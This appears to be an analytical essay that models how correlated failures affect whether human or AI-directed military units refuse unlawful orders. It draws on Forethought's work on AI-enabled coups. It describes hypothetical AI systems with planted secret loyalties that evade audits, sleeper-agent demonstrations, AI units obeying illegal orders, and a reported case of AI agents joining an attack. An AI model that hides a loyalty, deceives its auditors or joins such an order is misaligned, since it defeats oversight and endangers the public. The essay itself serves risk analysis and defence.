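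Every method described here estimates a rate from occasions similar to the one in question, but that occasion may have no precedent. A regiment that has guarded embassies for 30 years may never have been ordered to fire on its own city. Conspirators also choose when to act, so a coup does not happen on a randomly chosen day. Evidence is even scarcer when the feared failure is obedience to an unlawful order, because few governments will stage such an order to see who refuses it.

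### A procedure for the analyst

Suppose a government has ordered three companies out together 40 times. Company A refused twice, B three times and C four times. Two companies refused together once, and all three never did. An analyst could estimate the dependence between them as follows.

1. **Define the failure.** Say whose failure it is, which members form the group and how close in time failures must be to count as joint. Here the government counts a refusal by a whole company as a failure, the group is the three companies, and refusals of the same order are joint. Report these definitions beside every later number.
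2. **List the occasions.** Include the ones on which nobody failed, with the cause of each failure where known. Report the number of separate occasions, which is 40, and not the number of soldiers.
3. **Estimate each member's rate.** Report the rate and its interval. Company A refused 5% of the time, with an interval of 0.6% to 17%. B refused 7.5% of the time and C 10%.
4. **Count the joint failures directly.** Report the count and an exact bound, even if the count is zero. No total refusal in 40 occasions means that the all-fail rate is at most 7%.
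5. **Give the bounds that need no dependence assumption.** The all-fail rate cannot exceed company A's rate, which is 5% on the best estimate but could be 17%. Report the tighter bound that the data support, here the 7% from the direct count.
6. **Add dependence as a range.** Say where the range comes from, whether a similar force, scored near misses, staged tests or experts, and which model turns it into an all-fail rate. If the shared cause accounts for 5–30% of company A's refusals, the beta-factor model gives an all-fail rate of 0.3–1.5%. Independence would give 0.04%. Report all three figures, so that readers can see how much comes from the assumption.
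7. **Question the occasions.** Ask whether they resembled each other and whether the companies knew that some were exercises. If 20 of the 40 were announced exercises, only the other 20 count, and the bound in step 4 rises to 14%. Report the bound both ways.
8. **State where the estimate stops.** Report which kinds of occasion the record lacks, such as an order to fire on civilians, and give no figure for those. Then name the assumption that changed the answer most and the record that would test it. For these companies the assumption is the 5–30% range, and the useful record would be a note, after each refusal, of whether the other companies had received the same order and what they did.

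## Human and software-directed forces compared on one model

The seven cases produce several kinds of dependence figures. The table gives one figure for each body of records, with two rows each for human checking and separately written software.

| Group | What counts as a failure, and for whom | Dependence figure | Joint failures behind it | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of emergency diesel generators | Not starting, for the plant | α₂ = 0.008 | 1 event | Weight of the borrowed prior |
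| Student reactor operators, two steps each | A step done wrongly, for the plant | a = 20–100% | 1 or 2 for each pair of steps | Some students are weaker than others |
| Pairs of Dutch radiologists | A missed cancer, for the patient | ρ up to 0.54 | Up to 168 cancers | Tumours too small to see |
| 27 student-written programs | A wrong output, for the user | ρ = 0.018 | 1,255 inputs | One small problem |
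| 67 language models on mathematics | A wrong answer, for the user | ρ = 0.53, all-fail rate 5.2% | 17 problems that defeated all 67 | Possible errors in the answer key |
| Dallas police officers | Punished misconduct, for the department | 5% of incidents involved several officers | 131 incidents | What supervisors notice |
| Afghan soldiers and police | An attack on allied troops, for the coalition | 16% of attacks had several attackers | 15 attacks | Unreported lone attacks |
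| F-22 fighters near the date line | Lost navigation, for the US Air Force | 50–100% of the jets in flight | 1 event, six jets | Unclear how many crossed the line |
| OpenAI's agents on the message board | Joining the attack, for OpenAI and Hugging Face | p = 0.58 | 1 event, about 700 agents | Messages between the agents |

### Which figures may be compared

Different measures can give very different numbers for the same force. Suppose two guards each fail once in 100 occasions, and one in 20 of each guard's failures comes from a shared cause that disables both. Their ρ is about 0.05, their α₂ is 0.026, and the probability p that a guard fails when the shared cause occurs is 1. The agents' 0.58 and the Afghan attackers' 16% therefore don't show which group was more dependent.

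The figures for the radiologists, the student programs and the language models are all values of ρ, and in each case an experimenter or a later diagnosis supplied the right answer. These figures can be compared, although ρ also depends on how many cases were hard for everyone. Yang and Park's range for the operators is not comparable because it describes people repeating their own errors.

The share of events in which more than one member failed is available for the generators, the Dallas officers and the Afghan attackers. Comparing these shares is risky because a generator in a pair has one possible partner while an Afghan soldier had dozens, and the two human records include only reported events. The share also depends on the kind of failure. Ma and Kvarfordt put α₂ at 0.008 for generators that do not start, with a 90% range of 0.0009 to 0.022, and at 0.014 for generators that start and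 then stop.

For both the jets and the agents, the figure for the share of exposed members that failed in one shock comes from a single event.

None of these records covers units that had to decide whether to obey an unlawful order. An analyst comparing a human force with a software-directed one on that question has to assume how strongly the units' decisions depend on each other, then vary the assumption to see how much the result changes.

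### An unlawful order to 100 units

Suppose a ruler gives 100 units an unlawful order that needs at least 81 of them, so the order fails if 20 or more refuse. Each unit refuses with probability 0.3. The public relies on the refusals, so from its point of view the force fails when the order is carried out.

If the units decide independently, 30 refuse on average, and the order goes through only when 19 or fewer do. This happens about 0.9% of the time. Now suppose that all units act as one with probability ρ, as in the model Liu and colleagues use for AI agents, and decide separately otherwise. When they act as one, they all obey 70% of the time, so

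P(order goes through) = 0.7ρ + 0.009(1−ρ)

At ρ = 0.1 this is about 8%, and at ρ = 0.5 it is about 35%. Most of the risk comes from cases where the units all act together.

A different kind of dependence can produce the same ρ. Soldiers' willingness to refuse may rise and fall with public anger, pay or news from the front, while each unit makes its own decision. A beta-binomial model represents this by drawing a new refusal rate for each occasion from a beta distribution. With parameters 2.7 and 6.3, the average rate is 0.3 and ρ is 0.1, but the order goes through 27.5% of the time because the whole force's refusal rate is often below 20%.

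The beta-factor model adds two more versions. In one, a shared cause such as a rumour makes every unit refuse on about 4% of occasions, and on the other occasions each unit refuses 27% of the time. In the other version, a shared cause such as a strict doctrine makes every unit obey on 19% of occasions, and on the rest each unit refuses 37% of the time. Both give an average refusal rate of 0.3 and a ρ of 0.1.

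| How the units' refusals are linked | ρ | Order goes through | Refusal rate at which identical software does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 0 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| A shared cause makes every unit refuse | 0.1 | 4% | 96% |
| All units act as one on a tenth of occasions | 0.1 | 8% | 92% |
| A shared cause makes every unit obey | 0.1 | 19% | 81% |
| The refusal rate varies from occasion to occasion | 0.1 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
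| All units act as one on half of occasions | 0.5 | 35% | 65% |

Four forces with the same average refusal rate and the same ρ of 0.1 differ nearly sevenfold in how well they protect the public. Even a perfect measurement of ρ for a human army would therefore not determine how well that army protects the public, just as pairwise data did not determine how often three guards all fail.

### What identical software has to achieve

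If one program directs all 100 units and always treats the same order in the same way, ρ is 1. The order is carried out whenever the program obeys, however many units there are. If the program refuses 30% of unlawful orders, the same rate as the human units, 70% of those orders are carried out.

The last column of the table gives the refusal rate the program needs to protect the public as well as each human force. To match people who act as one on a tenth of occasions, it has to refuse 92% of unlawful orders, three times the rate of a single human unit. To match people whose readiness to refuse varies with events, it has to refuse 72.5%. The program can therefore make up for complete dependence by being more reliable, but how much more depends on a feature of human forces that nobody has measured.

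Copies of a language model, like the agents of July 2026, may not all act alike. If each copy independently refused a given order 30% of the time, 100 copies would stop it as often as 100 people who refused independently at the same rate. But a ruler who controls the machines can restart a copy that refuses and repeat the order. If the copy has a fresh 30% chance of refusing each time, only about one copy in 400 would refuse five times in a row, so nearly all the copies would soon obey. A person remembers having refused, and repeating the order may strengthen the refusal. Random refusals protect the public only if the ruler has one attempt, or if the software keeps a record of refusals that the ruler cannot erase.

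### Lawful orders

When a commander gives lawful orders, each refusal is a failure. Suppose an order needs 81 of the 100 units to obey, and each human unit refuses 10% of the time through fear, confusion or a mistaken view of the law. If the units decide independently, 0.2% of lawful orders fail. If they all make the same decision on a tenth of occasions (ρ = 0.1) and otherwise decide independently, 1.2% fail. In a beta-binomial force with the same ρ, 15.5% fail.

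A single program that refused 10% of lawful orders would stop 10% of them, which is worse for the commander than the independent force but better than the force whose refusal rate varies. To match people who act as a single unit on a tenth of occasions, the program would have to refuse no more than 1.2% of lawful orders and at least 92% of unlawful ones.

Suppose a program refuses 5% of lawful orders and 85% of unlawful ones, letting the other 15% through. The force that acts as one on a tenth of occasions does better on both counts, letting through 8% of unlawful orders and stopping 1.2% of lawful ones. The force with a varying refusal rate does worse on both, at 27.5% and 15.5%. The public and the commander would both prefer the first force to the program and the program to the second force, although the program performs the same in both comparisons.

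The public and the commander would disagree about changes to the program itself. Making it more likely to refuse any order stops more unlawful orders but also more lawful ones. Only improving its ability to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones helps both.

### When a few units are enough

The example assumes that carrying out the order takes most of the force. Coups often take much less, and when only a small part of the force is needed, dependence has the opposite effect.

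Suppose a conspirator needs only 10 of the 100 units, and each unit refuses 80% of the time. If the units decide independently, 20 obey on average, and at least 10 obey about 99.8% of the time. If one program directs them all and refuses 80% of the time, the conspirator succeeds 20% of the time. In general, independent decisions make the conspirator less likely to succeed when the order needs more units than would obey on average, and more likely when it needs fewer.

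This calculation leaves out what the remaining units do. Eighty loyal human units might defeat the twenty that joined the conspirator, but if the program controlling all the units obeyed the conspirator, no loyal units would remain. The threshold for a coup is therefore the number of units needed to seize the government and keep the others from intervening, which is harder to state than the number needed to carry out an ordinary order.

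### The argument that many people spread power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the best-known case that replacing people with software would remove a safeguard. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, which leaves many people able to refuse an unlawful order. AI systems that could do all of this work would let one person command a force without persuading anyone, and Forethought warns that these systems could be loyal to that person in two ways.

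Systems with a singular loyalty openly give priority to one leader. Forethought describes a hypothetical crisis in which an army buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey an illegal order. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because a president can ask for obedience as commander-in-chief and an army in a hurry can agree.

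AI systems with a secret loyalty appear to serve the state but follow a hidden principal. Forethought thinks such a loyalty is most likely to come from the head of a leading AI company who has replaced employees with obedient AI systems. Those systems could build the loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to later ones, until an army bought software that carried it.

Forethought also describes a danger that does not depend on loyalty. If one company's AI designs most of an army's systems, those systems may share software, and an attacker who finds a few flaws could take control of most of them. In reliability terms, the shared design is the coupling factor and the attack is the cause.

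Forethought's argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2025, deployed widely and able to replace soldiers completely. Forethought says that secretly planting a loyalty in a prominent system would have been very difficult in 2025, and that detection methods will also improve. The argument also depends on human soldiers being reasonably independent of each other, which is an empirical question.

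### Two replies

One reply is that soldiers are less independent than their number suggests, because they share training, pay, commanders and news. With a ρ of 0.1, 100 units give about as much information as nine independent ones. The worst of the four forces at ρ = 0.1 lets through more than a quarter of unlawful orders. On this view, a human force already behaves partly like a single system, and the public loses less by automating it than Forethought fears.

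The evidence for this reply is mixed. Radiologists who read the same X-ray miss many of the same cancers, but police academy classmates in Chicago used force almost independently of each other from week to week. Neither group faced an order from a ruler. Forethought's own account of why coups are rare in mature democracies relies on dependence between soldiers, who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. That shared expectation protects the public while it lasts, but Forethought notes that plotters often succeed by making a coup look inevitable, and soldiers' expectations about each other then help the plotters.

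Software could strengthen that link between people. Forethought imagines officers who all take strategic advice from one AI system. Someone who secretly controlled the system could use it to tell every officer that the rest of the army supported the coup. The officers would still be human and decide individually, but they would all have received the same false message. A planner who counts only armed machines as software-directed would miss this common cause.

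Dependence could also be an advantage. Soldiers who refuse an unlawful order risk punishment and may not know whether anyone will join them. Software trained to refuse would have no career to protect, and if one unit recognised an order as unlawful, all 100 would. A program that refused 99% of unlawful orders would protect the public about as well as the independent people in the example and better than any of the dependent forces.

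Forethought accepts part of this, since it recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups. But it points out that the hardest orders are those whose legality is in dispute. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each claim to be lawful, and a copy in the field may not know enough to judge between them. A leader could also use capable AI to prepare a legal justification designed to persuade the software. If a justification that persuades one copy persuades all of them, the 99% measured on plain cases would be weak evidence of how the copies would respond to a disputed order.

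The commander also worries that an enemy who learned how to make a lawful order look unlawful could stop every software-directed unit at once. The same trick would probably deceive fewer human units, although a forged message from headquarters can reach all of them too.

Neither reply settles who decides what the software refuses. Thousands of soldiers would each decide whether to refuse based on their own upbringing and conscience, while the program's behaviour depends on the people who write its instructions and train it. Even a well-designed program would replace the soldiers' separate decisions with a single one.

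### Planted loyalties have no failure record

The break-even rates assume that the program's refusals in tests predict what it will do. A planted loyalty breaks that assumption. Let π be the probability that the program secretly serves the person giving the unlawful order, and let r be its refusal rate if it does not. Then

P(order goes through) = π + (1−π)(1−r)

With r = 0.99 and π = 0.05, the order goes through about 6% of the time, mostly because of π. To match the human force that lets 8% through, a program with r = 0.99 needs a π of at most about 7%. Increasing r to 1 raises this limit only to 8%.

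Nobody can estimate π from a record of failures. A program with an unused hidden loyalty leaves the same record as a program without one, so a thousand correct refusals do not lower π if only one particular instruction would trigger the loyalty. There are no near misses to count and no similar forces on which to base a prior. Forethought cites demonstrations of AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them. These show that such a model is possible, but not how often anyone builds one.

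Experiments can measure how well auditors find planted loyalties. One team could give another a set of models, some with a loyalty planted in them, and record the share d that the auditors find. If the audit of a real program then finds nothing, π falls to

π(1−d) / (π(1−d) + 1 − π)

If π starts at 10%, an audit that detects half of planted loyalties lowers it to 5.3% when it finds nothing, and one that detects 90% lowers it to 1.1%, assuming no false alarms. The starting value is still a judgement, and the detection rate d would probably be too high, because a conspirator inside a leading company could have better AI than the auditors and could hide the loyalty more carefully than the test team did. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced them.

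People can also hold secret loyalties, but even the spy John Walker recruited only three others. A conspirator who plants a loyalty in software shared by every unit gains control of them all for the effort of recruiting one person.

### Different models

Forethought recommends that armies build their systems with AI from several independent companies. In the 100-unit example, suppose each program refuses 80% of unlawful orders and 2% of lawful ones, and the programs decide independently. The table also shows how often a conspirator who needs only 10 units could get them if nobody intervened.

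| Programs, with equal shares of the units | Unlawful order needing 81 units goes through | Refusals stop a lawful order | A conspirator gets at least 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 67% |

Diversity greatly reduces the risk from an order that needs nearly the whole force, because each program directs at least 20 units and can stop the order alone. Diversity also stops more of the commander's orders and gives a conspirator who needs few units more programs to try. Buying from several companies therefore prevents small coups only if the other programs would act against the one that joined. The division of units also matters. If one program directed 85 units and another directed 15, the first could carry out the large order without the second.

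The figures also assume that the programs refuse independently. If the refusals of two programs correlate at 0.5, an unlawful order that needs 81 units goes through 12% of the time instead of 4%, which halves the benefit of the second program. Chen found correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between the errors that models from different companies made on exam questions. If refusals correlated that strongly, the order would go through 10–11% of the time. Nobody has published a correlation for refusals of orders.

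Some sellers of AI systems assume that errors are fully independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), written for the company Lyzr, proposes running each small task several times and taking a vote. Its main calculation treats errors as independent if each run uses a different random seed, which is a weak reason to expect different mistakes. Under that assumption, a vote of five runs cuts a 5% error rate to about 0.1%. But Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one strong model, which suggests that the runs would behave like a single run 80% of the time. The vote would then cut the error rate only to 4%. The paper does examine correlated errors and recommends mixing models.

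Buying models from different companies does not ensure that they fail independently. Spiro, whose three models came from rival companies, suggests that they make similar errors because they learn from much of the same internet text, go through similar training on human feedback and share one basic design. Kim and colleagues report an even closer match between two models from Meta, which gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. One was a version of the other that could also read images. Two contractors who adapted the same base model might sell an army programs that have the same weaknesses under different names.

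For an army buying these programs, the relevant test is to give the candidates the same disputed orders and see which ones each refuses. Tieman and Markou borrow the ecological idea of response diversity, in which species that do the same job react differently to a disturbance and so keep the job going. Differences in the meaning of models' answers did not help. The pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning scored 0.139 for shared wrong answers, and the most similar pairs scored 0.141. Different writing patterns were linked to fewer shared errors on all ten benchmarks, but the link was modest and on six of them could have been chance.

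Different programs can still fail together if they rely on the same source. In simulations for *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), a panel that acted on the votes of two out of three AI reviewers failed on 0.2–1.3% of unsafe tasks without a shared fault, and on 82–99.6% with one, such as a wrong result from a tool. Two rival programs that get their reports from one headquarters would be vulnerable in the same way.

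### Rival services and separate officials

For a human force, the counterpart of a second model is a second service with its own recruits, paymaster and commanders. Suppose the 100 units belong to two services of 50, and events in one have no effect on the other. If each service's refusal rate varies as described earlier, with ρ = 0.1 within the service, the unlawful order succeeds 18% of the time instead of 27.5%, because a low refusal rate in one service is no longer a sign of a low rate in the other.

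Splitting the force can also make the order more likely to go through. If each service acts as one on a tenth of occasions and the services are otherwise independent, the order goes through about 13% of the time, compared with 8% for a single force. With two services, there are more occasions on which one obeys as a block and supplies 50 units. The other service, with 70% of its units obeying on average, usually supplies the remaining 31. The public is worse off even though the average ρ across all 100 units has roughly halved.

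A government might use both human and software-directed units, with each group large enough to stop an unlawful order. This would at least prevent one program from deciding everything. But if the human officers used the same AI system as the software-directed units to interpret the law, the two groups would share their most important component.

Forethought suggests another kind of diversity, in which orders go through several officials or need their approval, possibly with a veto for judges. Suppose an order must pass one program that refuses 70% of unlawful orders and two officials who each refuse half. If all three decide independently, 7.5% of unlawful orders get through, about the same as with the human force that acts as one a tenth of the time. If the ruler appointed both officials and they always agree, 15% get through. A third official from the same office would then add nothing,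 but a judge whom the ruler cannot dismiss might add a great deal.

Planted loyalties are the hardest problem for these remedies. If two companies each had an independent 5% chance of delivering software that secretly served the same conspirator, the chance that both would do so would be 1 in 400. If both companies used the same AI model to write their software, a loyalty planted in that model could reach both products, and the chance that both would serve the conspirator could be as high as 1 in 20. This is why Forethought's rule covers the AI systems that armies and their suppliers use to develop weapons, as well as the weapons themselves.
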